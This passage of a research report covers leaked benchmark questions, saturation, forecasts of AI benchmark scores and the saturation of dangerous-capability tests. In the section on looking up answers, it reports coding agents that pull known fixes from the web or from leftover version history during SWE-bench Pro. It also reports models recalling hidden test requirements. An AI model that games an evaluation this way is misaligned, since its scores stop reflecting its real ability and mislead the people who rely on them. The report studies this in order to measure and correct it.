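Synthetic data, generated by one model and used to train another, can also contain test material, because the first model may repeat or rephrase questions it has memorized. Finally, an agent with internet access can look up an answer during the test, and checking the training data can't detect this.

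### Methods of detection

| Method | What researchers compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Test questions and training data | Needs access to the training data and can miss rewordings |
| Recall probe | Test questions and text the model produces | Misses memorized material that the prompt fails to bring out |
| Time split | Scores on questions from before and after the training cutoff | Newer questions may be harder or less familiar |
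| Twin test | Scores on the old test and on a newly written copy | The two tests may differ in difficulty |
| Perturbed questions | Scores on original and altered questions | The alteration may make a question harder |

*IronLLM* (2026), a report on a small language model, describes a recent text-overlap check. The developers indexed every five-word sequence in the benchmark questions and looked for training documents that shared many of them, giving rare sequences more weight. For the data used in later training, they also looked for reworded questions by comparing sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. They counted a reworded item as a leak only if it asked for the same thing as the test question.

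An overlap shows that a question was in the training data, but not that its presence there raised the score. To measure the effect, researchers need to compare scores on the same or equivalent questions with and without exposure.

### Experiments that insert test questions into training

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models from scratch and added questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU, at random points in the training data. They inserted different groups of questions 4, 12, 32 or 144 times and left out another 10,000 questions for comparison. They trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, which the "Chinchilla" scaling laws recommend for the best use of computing power.

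| Parameters | Training tokens | Score with no copies | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 2.5 billion | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 7 billion | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 15.5 billion | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

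Four copies of the test questions in the training data raised the largest model's score by more than 15 points. Bordt and colleagues estimate that a single copy could add up to 3 points to the 774-million-parameter model's score, although 10,000 questions would make up only 0.003% of its training data.

Leaked questions raised accuracy less when models trained on more data. For the smallest model, 12 copies of each question added 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount, but made no measurable difference at 15 times the Chinchilla amount. The researchers then inserted all the copies early in a long training run. After further training on five times the Chinchilla amount of new text, even questions repeated 144 times no longer affected accuracy. Some of the effect persisted when the researchers instead trained the model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens.

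The gain from leaked questions also faded in a larger model. Bordt and colleagues inserted four copies of four benchmarks into the training data of a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Scores rose by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, leaving about 2 points. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the insertion experiment on a 1-billion-parameter model and also found substantial forgetting.

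Models are less likely to forget test questions they see late in training. Bordt and colleagues estimate from Llama 3 405B's training settings that the model has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data, but it is unclear how much of the rest it has forgotten. Questions spread evenly through training also had a stronger effect than those bunched at the start or end, and web copies of a popular benchmark may well be spread this way.

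These were mostly multiple-choice tests, where a model only has to prefer the right option. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied MATH, where the model has to write out a solution. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on data containing up to 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems. Accuracy changed little with up to 10 copies but jumped at about 100. That is a very large amount of test data, about 140 million tokens, or 2% of the largest model's training data and 20% of the smallest's.

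The gain vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. It also fell sharply when they sampled the model's words more randomly, because one wrong word can derail a memorized solution. But these models were too small to solve MATH problems by reasoning, so they could score only by reciting memorized solutions. A stronger model might learn something from a leaked solution that helps it solve a changed version of the problem.

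*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) found gains that did survive rewording. The experiment used 2,048 invented database and Python tasks with four options each. The right option depended on an arbitrary fact that a model could not work out from the task. Singh trained two copies of each model on the facts for different halves of the tasks, so for every task, one copy had seen the fact and the other had not.

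Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, from a chance level of 25%. The gain was 3.2 to 10.3 points on reworded tasks and 2.8 to 5.6 points on tasks with a changed structure. All versions depended on the same hidden fact. This may explain the difference from the MATH experiment, because a leaked fact can still help when the wording changes but a memorized string of text may not.

### GSM1k and newer tests of the same kind

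To test for leaked questions in a commercial model, whose training data they can't alter, outsiders can write a new test that closely matches the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Human annotators wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The researchers matched the two tests on the estimated number of solution steps and the size of the answers.

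Annotators who saw four GSM8K problems and one from the new test, GSM1k, picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, other annotators solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k was probably no harder.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
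| Command | 44.7% | 38.3% | 6.5 |
| Xwin-Math-13B | 66.0% | 59.6% | 6.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 |

The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new test than on the original at almost every size. Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models scored nearly the same on both. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, which leads Zhang and colleagues to suggest that strong models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them.

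Leaked questions explain only part of these gaps. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but did not assign the text an unusually high probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its synthetic training data passed on the correct chains of reasoning. Training on similar problems would also produce a gap.

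Newer evidence of leaks is more direct. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The paper counted a leak only if the output matched both the complete question and its reference answer.

| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
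|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (main set) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In one case, Baidu's ERNIE model reproduced a typing error from the original test. When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. This correction is too harsh on those questions, because the model could have solved some of them anyway, but it misses anything the model memorized and did not recite.

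The same researchers also tested finished models on 89 software tasks with slightly changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are larger than the GSM1k gaps, but the altered tasks may be harder than the originals.

Kimi's reasoning gives a clearer sign of exposure. One task asks for a Bach-style harmony but does not specify vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. An automatic judge found such hidden rules in Kimi's normal work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

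### LiveCodeBench and comparisons by date

A model can't have memorized a question that was first published after its training data ended. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to look for leaks. It includes 511 problems that three programming-contest sites published between May 2023 and May 2024, and records the date of each.

DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the problems that the site LeetCode published in May 2023, but almost none of those from September, when DeepSeek released its models. GPT-4o scored lower on LeetCode problems published after its November 2023 cutoff. Codestral, a model from Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

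Contamination of the LeetCode problems is the best explanation for DeepSeek's sharp drop in scores. If the problems had become harder, other models' scores would probably have fallen sharply too, but those of GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and the Claude 3 models did not. Scores on problems from another site, AtCoder, also stayed fairly stable. The smaller drops are less certain, because there were only about 20 LeetCode problems a month.

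Without such comparisons, a time split can mislead. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, asked five leading models to forecast real events whose outcomes became known only after the models' training cutoffs. Four of the five did better on the earlier questions, although they could not have memorized the answers. Training data is more useful for forecasting events soon after the cutoff than later ones, so forecasts get worse as events move further from it.

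Zhang and Stadie propose two better tests. One checks for a sudden drop in performance exactly at the cutoff, since ordinary knowledge should fade gradually. The other subtracts the change in a similar model that could not have seen any of the answers. The tests found no significant leakage in five models whose simple before-and-after gaps had suggested it. Outdated knowledge probably matters less for programming puzzles than for news, but a before-and-after gap on puzzles still doesn't prove a leak.

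A time split, which compares scores on older and newer problems, can also miss a leak. *Test of Time* (2025) used a language model to rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing the solutions. On the rewritten problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer did clearly worse on the later ones than on the earlier ones. Rewriting may have removed the cues that triggered memorized answers, so a model that shows no drop on rewritten questions may still have seen the originals.

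### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. It found that many tasks were faulty and that models had seen some of the answers.

OpenAI's audit covered the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. Of the 82 tasks with serious faults, 49 had tests so narrow that they rejected correct repairs. In one task, the tests fail unless the repair creates a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the instructions. Another 26 had tests that were too wide, checking for features that were not in the instructions. In one of these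 tasks, the tests cover three bugs, though the task description includes only one.

These faults remained after a quality check in 2024, in which three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to select the 500 in the benchmark.

Signs of exposure first appeared in OpenAI's own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the instructions did not specify. The model's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

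OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from one original fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced details of the task and its fix. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given them away, so OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases. The results show that all three models had seen some tasks, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points this added to their scores.

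Tests that reject correct repairs lower the ceiling and delay saturation, while exposure raises scores and brings saturation forward. Exposure helps most on the faulty tasks, because a model that remembers the original fix knows the function name the tests require. If the earlier estimate of an 84% ceiling without inside knowledge is right, models can reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified only through exposure.

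Some tests had the opposite fault and accepted wrong repairs, which raises scores without any leak. *SWE-ABS* (2026) generated plausible but incorrect repairs that passed the existing tests, then added new tests to catch them. It strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks, and the average score of the top five agents fell by 14.6 points.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is higher than the roughly 70% of tasks that aren't broken, so models must have passed some of the broken ones. Weak tests explain part of this, and agents may also have found the answers while working on the tasks.

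### Looking up answers during the test

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's study from the coding-software company Cursor, used an AI auditor to read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting. In 63% of its successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web and sometimes from the project's version history, which the test had left on the machine.

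Jain then deleted the version history and blocked most internet access.

| Test | Model | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Opus 4.8 therefore passed 90% on SWE-bench Multilingual only with open internet access. The older Opus 4.6 barely benefited from open access on either test. GPT models generally lost less than Opus 4.8 under the restrictions, at most 6.6 points (Hyrax, 2026). Leaked answers can thus affect scores more as agents get better at searching, even if the answers never enter their training data.

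### How far memorization moves the saturation date

Suppose a model has memorized a share c of the questions and answers the rest with accuracy s. If the memorized questions are a random sample, its score is

observed score = c + (1 − c)s

If a model has memorized a fraction c of the test questions and its true accuracy is s, the leak adds c(1 − s) to its score, because the model would have solved some of the memorized questions anyway. With c = 0.3 and s = 0.8, the observed score is 86%, only 6 points above the true accuracy.

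The Cursor data provide a rough check on the formula. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% and retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, so c is about 0.55. Using its score under restricted access, s = 0.73, the formula predicts 87.8%, close to the actual result. Opus 4.8 could apparently have repaired about three quarters of the bugs whose fixes it looked up.

To reach an observed score of 90%, the model needs an accuracy of (0.9 − c)/(1 − c) on the other questions. Under the capability-score equation, the leak brings that date forward by

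ln(9/(9 − 10c)) / (αg)

where α is the benchmark's slope and g is the yearly gain in capability. The table uses a gain of 0.59 units a year and the slopes estimated earlier for HumanEval (5) and GPQA Diamond (2.3).

| Share memorized (c) | Accuracy needed on the rest | Months earlier, slope 5 | Months earlier, slope 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89.5% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 88.9% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 85.7% | 1.6 | 3.6 |
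| 50% | 80.0% | 3.3 | 7.2 |
| 80% | 50.0% | 8.9 | 19.4 |

The effect is larger if the model would otherwise get the memorized questions wrong. If it has memorized 10% of the questions and would otherwise have missed all of them, it reaches 90% when its true accuracy is 80%, which is 3 to 7 months early instead of 2 to 4 weeks.

Even if leaks caused all of the five largest GSM1k gaps, this formula implies that the models memorized between 10% and 30% of GSM8K, which would move the date by less than four months. The drops on altered software tasks correspond to memorizing 35% to 50% of the tasks, which would move the date by two to seven months. The newer benchmarks that have reached 90% took between 14 and 73 months, so for most of them, a shift of this size would be less than half of that time.

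Private tests such as FrontierMath's Tier 4 also saturate, so general improvement and training on similar tasks must account for most of the rise on them. Among the prominent benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified is the most likely to have saturated because of leaks, since its faulty tasks may have kept models that had not seen its questions below 90%.

Leaked questions distort early scores more than late ones. If a model has memorized 30% of a test from the start, it reaches 50% four to eight months early but 90% only two to four months early. The climb from 50% to 90% then looks slower than it is, and a forecaster who extends the early trend will predict saturation too late.

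## Past forecasts of benchmark scores compared with the results

Most published forecasts of benchmark scores since 2021 have been too low. The largest errors were in forecasts for mathematics and for dates several years away. Forecasts for one year ahead have been more accurate, with some too high and others too low. Extending a trend has usually worked better than relying on judgment, if the forecaster chose the right trend.

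### MATH and MMLU, forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on MATH, MMLU and two other benchmarks. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the scores for the end of June each year from 2022 to 2025. For June 2022 they predicted 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The best scores turned out to be 50.3% and 67.5%, so the forecasts were too low by 38 and 10 points. The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025.

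The MATH error was large largely because of when the deadline fell. Google announced Minerva, which scored 50.3%, in the last days of June. If the deadline had been a month earlier, the published record would still have been 6.9%, and the forecast would have looked slightly too high. Records can stay flat for a year and then jump in a day, so a single forecast for a fixed date is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill.

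A larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, followed between June and October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it, the 169 participants included experts in the subjects of the questions and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to what actually happened.

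| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Suppose each benchmark figure is the probability a group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. Over many questions, a well-calibrated group would then have about half of its figures above 50%, but all six figures here are below 50%. If the three benchmarks were independent, a well-calibrated group would have a 0.8% chance of three figures at or below 20.1%, as the superforecasters had, and an 8% chance of three at or below 43.5%, as the experts had. The true chances are higher because the same advances in language models raised all three scores. The experts may just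 have been unlucky, but the superforecasters probably underestimated progress.

The questions resolved by mid-2025, so the forecasts looked less than three years ahead. For MATH, the size of the error depends on the exact deadline, because models first passed 90% in September 2024. A forecast for June 2024 would be off by fewer points than the same forecast for June 2025.

The institute also compared people with two mechanical rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. Over the 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters beat neither rule. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. This is only indirect evidence about AI. Many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that hardly moved, and the no-change rule does well on those. On MATH, the no-change rule would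 have predicted about 50%.

### The AI 2025 survey

The website AI Digest asked people in late 2024 to forecast the best AI benchmark scores at the end of 2025. It recruited its 421 participants mainly through X and its own newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were more optimistic about AI progress than most people. Epoch AI helped analyze the results. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised three of the starting scores.

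| Benchmark | Record at the start | After o3 | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 |
| Cybench (hacking-contest tasks) | 35% | no change | 62% | 82% | −20 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | no change | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 |

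RE-Bench uses a different scale, where 0 is the starting code and 1 is a strong human solution. On the four tests scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points. A forecast of no change would have missed by 40 points, or by 30 if it had started from the o3 scores.

Log-odds, which the capability-score equation also uses, measure these errors more fairly than points do. In log-odds, the Cybench record rose almost twice as much as the median forecaster expected, and the OSWorld record about 1.4 times as much. If progress was steady through the year, models reached the forecast levels about six months early on Cybench and three months early on OSWorld.

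Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations to find out why forecasters underestimated the Cybench score. Many forecasters said the test looked hard but did not extrapolate from the existing trend in its scores. Many also thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores because evidence of hacking ability would attract scrutiny, but the companies reported them anyway. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks, eight more than the 24 implied by the median forecast of 62%.

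Epoch AI first recorded an OSWorld result of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points.

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, but partly by luck. Nobody then knew how many of the answer keys were wrong. If the wrong keys limited the maximum score to about 67%, as Epoch AI's warning of May 2026 implied, a score of 40.7% corresponds to about 61% on a test with correct keys. The forecasters would then have underestimated the models' ability by about 20 points, an error that the wrong keys happened to cancel.

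Faulty tasks may also explain why the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Forecasters reasoned that companies were training hard for this test and that scores rise quickly in the middle of an S-curve. Epoch AI agreed with this reasoning and was puzzled by the shortfall. It doubted that faulty tasks had held scores to about 80%, because 87% of the tasks had each been solved by at least one model. About a month later, OpenAI's audit implied that a model without inside knowledge could score at most about 84%, below the median forecast of 88%. However, models passed 88% by April 2026, at most four months after the forecast date.

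The survey also asked about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median participant gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high during 2025, and it did. According to Epoch AI, participants had not expected models to give non-experts meaningful help. They gave a 60% chance to a smaller increase in the cybersecurity rating and a 65% chance to a smaller increase in the model autonomy rating, and both happened.

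### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the forecasts of 339 experts from the first three rounds. The median expert expected the best score on FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 to rise from 19% to 75% by the end of 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts had a central forecast of 90% or more. Models passed 90% by September 2026, more than four years before the forecast date.

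Benjamin Todd, a writer and one of the panelists, later scored his own answers in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He reports forecasting a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. The record was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026, 62 points above his forecast.

Todd gives two reasons. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so many of the forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also had not realized that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. This is consistent with the capability-score equation, in which the first step is 0.71 in log-odds and the second is 0.81, while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.2.

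The panel's forecasts for programming were also too low. In late 2025 the median expert predicted a score of 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure almost as soon as the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd puts the record at 53% by the end of 2025. A reader's comment on the institute's post notes that this set has only 15 problems, so scores of 33% and 53% would mean five and eight problems solved. Each problem would be worth almost 7 percentage points, which makes the exact score hard to forecast.

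AI's progress in mathematics outside the benchmarks also surprised forecasters. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, and Todd gave 7%. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need new ideas.

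### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third among the 421 participants in the AI 2025 survey, despite predicting scores that were too high on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where o3 raised the record from about 2% to 24% a week after Cotra answered. In a review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra concluded that the benchmark forecasts had been somewhat too optimistic and made new ones for the end of 2026.

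Cotra's forecasts included ten practical tasks in five areas, such as video games, event planning and mathematics. Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of the five easier tasks by the end of 2026, and about 20% for each of the five harder ones. Planned Obsolescence (2026) scored them in August. Models had clearly done two of the easier tasks, beating a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably done a third, making a simple visual novel. They had arguably done only one of the harder tasks, writing a publishable mathematics paper. AI had found the results, but people doubted that it could write them up well enough.

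Cotra estimates that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. The forecast probabilities imply about five completed tasks by the end of the year. AI had completed about four, counting the doubtful cases, when roughly 60% of the forecast period had passed, or about 1.3 times the implied pace. But there were only ten tasks, and two were doubtful cases, so well-calibrated forecasts could also have produced this result. Only mathematics was clearly ahead. Video and event planning were roughly on schedule, and no AI was close to organizing a wedding.

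### Forecasters who expected too much

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario about very rapid AI progress, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would be 85% by mid-2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) acknowledge in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the actual record was 74.5%. Models reached 85% between February and April 2026, eight to ten months late. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that, across all the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026, when they had more data.

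Predictions on social media have missed by more. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of such predictions, includes a forecast that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam would reach 75% by the end of 2025. The record at the end of that year was 37.2%, and by September 2026 it had reached 65.0%, even with tools. Most of the collected predictions about 2025 were too optimistic. The collection attributes part of this to selection, since people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot to happen.

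Todd similarly concludes that forecasts by the heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Advances they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

### Judgment compared with extrapolation

Todd's FrontierMath forecast of 32% can be compared with one from the capability-score equation. If the record was 19% in September 2025 and the best models gained 0.55 capability units a year, the equation gives 56% at the end of 2026 for a benchmark with a slope of 2.3, like GPQA Diamond, and 90% for one with a slope of 5, like HumanEval. Both figures are closer than Todd's to the final score of 94%, but only the second is closer than the 75% that the median expert expected by 2030. The comparison somewhat favors the equation, because the growth rate comes from data up to late 2025 and the repair of the answer keys in June 2026 raised the final score.

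The panel may have gone wrong by extrapolating from an older, slower trend, judging by its forecasts of time horizons. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The figure was then 1.5 hours. The median expert answered 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Before mid-2024, horizons doubled every seven months, a pace that gives 3.4 hours. But they had since been doubling every four months, according to Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026), and that pace gives 6.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had predicted six hours, and in October he seemed to be on track.

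The median expert also expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours only in 2030. The horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026, and even at the slower doubling time it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

Cotra forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026. Extending the same two trends from Claude Opus 4.5's 4.8 hours gives 15 hours with a seven-month doubling time and 35 hours with a four-month one. Cotra's range of 15 to about 40 hours covered both. By early March, Cotra already thought the central forecast looked too low.

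For the Epoch Capabilities Index, Cotra simply extended the trend, forecasting a rise from 154 points to 169 by the end of 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, though Epoch AI had changed its method since the forecast. An index of 169 implied a score of about 85% on FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, but Cotra lowered that forecast to 80%, expecting progress to slow near the top. The record had reached 94% by September. The adjustment made the forecast less accurate, although even 80% would probably have been out of reach without the June repairs.

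A forecaster can also look at which problems models solve occasionally. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that the best single run scored 29% in 2025, but that models had together solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch AI expected later models to solve such problems reliably. On SWE-bench Verified, the best single score in early 2026 was 80.9% and the pooled score across models was 87%, which single models passed within months. But pooled scores can't exceed a benchmark's ceiling either. FrontierMath's apparent limit of just under 70% is close to the ceiling later implied by its faulty answer keys, so some of the problems that seemed out of reach may have been faulty.

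Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, draw on traders' judgment and react quickly to news. In December 2024, traders in Manifold's small play-money market *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* put the chance of reaching 80% by the end of 2026 at about 20%. By July 2025 they had raised it to 57%. The expert panel was much more pessimistic at about the same time.

Traders did worse on Tier 4. In February 2026, traders in Manifold's market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more by the end of the year, and their median forecast was a score of about 64%. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September. A score of 90% was almost certainly impossible on the original version because of its faulty answer keys, so the traders needed to predict the repair as well as the models' progress.

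Extrapolation is less reliable at turning points. When Ho and colleagues extended the trend from September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, their forecast was also too low. Forecasters also have to decide how much history to use, and that choice accounts for most of the difference between 3.4 and 6.4 hours.

### The direction of the errors

The next table compares the date by which forecasters expected a score with the date when models reached it.

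| Forecast | Due | Reached | Months early or late |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro 33% (expert panel, 2025) | end of 2030 | December 2025 | 60 early |
| FrontierMath 75% (expert panel, 2025) | end of 2030 | by September 2026 | at least 51 early |
| MATH 50% (Hypermind, 2021) | June 2025 | June 2022 | 36 early |
| FrontierMath 32% (Todd, 2025) | end of 2026 | by December 2025 | at least 12 early |
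| FrontierMath 80% (Cotra, 2026) | end of 2026 | by September 2026 | at least 3 early |
| SWE-bench Verified 88% (AI 2025 survey) | end of 2025 | by April 2026 | up to 4 late |
| SWE-bench Verified 85% (*AI 2027*) | mid-2025 | February–April 2026 | 8 to 10 late |
| Humanity's Last Exam 75% (social media, 2025) | end of 2025 | not by September 2026 | more than 8 late |

Forecasts with closer deadlines have smaller errors, even as a share of the time they cover. The forecasts for 2030 missed by about 80% to 100% of that time, compared with half or less in the AI 2025 survey. But one-year forecasts can also be badly wrong. The 2021 forecast for MATH was 38 points too low after ten months, and results passed Todd's forecast within five months.

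Forecasters probably do tend to predict scores that are too low, but several features of the past forecasts exaggerate this tendency. One is that a record score cannot fall. When Todd predicted a rise from 19% to 32%, the forecast could be at most 13 points too high but as much as 68 points too low. Averaging such errors in points will make forecasters look too cautious even if they are equally likely to miss in either direction.

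Grading forecasts before their deadline also skews the results toward underestimates, because a score can pass a forecast early, but a forecast that hasn't been reached may still come true. Todd and Cotra graded their forecasts for the end of 2026 in October and August, respectively, with months left.

The forecasts in the table are also far from independent, since six of the eight concern mathematics or the same software test, and the arrival of reasoning models caused most of the surprises. Outside mathematics the record is more mixed. Forecasts were too low on Cybench, OSWorld and LiveCodeBench Pro but too high on SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam. Cotra reports choosing the practical tasks for 2026 partly because they were easy to specify, which also made them easier for AI systems. The record therefore supports expecting faster progress than experts predict on well-defined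 tests with checkable answers. It is weaker evidence about less clearly defined abilities, for which few people have made forecasts that can be scored.

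## Saturation of dangerous-capability tests in developers' and evaluators' reports

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, many of the company's tests could no longer show that the model was below its danger thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, states that the model "has saturated most of our automated evaluations" of AI research ability. Anthropic also calls its harder biology tests "largely saturated" and says the model saturated all its cyber tests. Early saturation is a more serious problem for these tests than for ordinary benchmarks, because a developer has to choose safeguards before release even if it no longer has a working test.

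### How a low score supports a safety claim

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds and the safeguards a model needs once it crosses them. Two thresholds were in doubt for Opus 4.6. A model crosses AI R&D-4 if it can fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and CBRN-4 if it can substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

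Nobody can safely test whether a model can help build a weapon by letting it try, so developers use proxies such as virology questions. Most of Anthropic's are rule-out tests, which assume that a model with the dangerous capability would reach a certain score. If that is true, a model that scores lower lacks the capability. A model that reaches the score may still lack it, because a model can answer virology questions without being able to guide a weapons program. Anthropic writes that crossing a rule-out threshold means only that the test can no longer rule the capability out. It also has some rule-in tests, which set a higher bar, but even then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide based on all the evidence.

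An invented example shows how much a test result can change the estimated risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability, and that a model with the capability would pass the test 95% of the time.

| Share of harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
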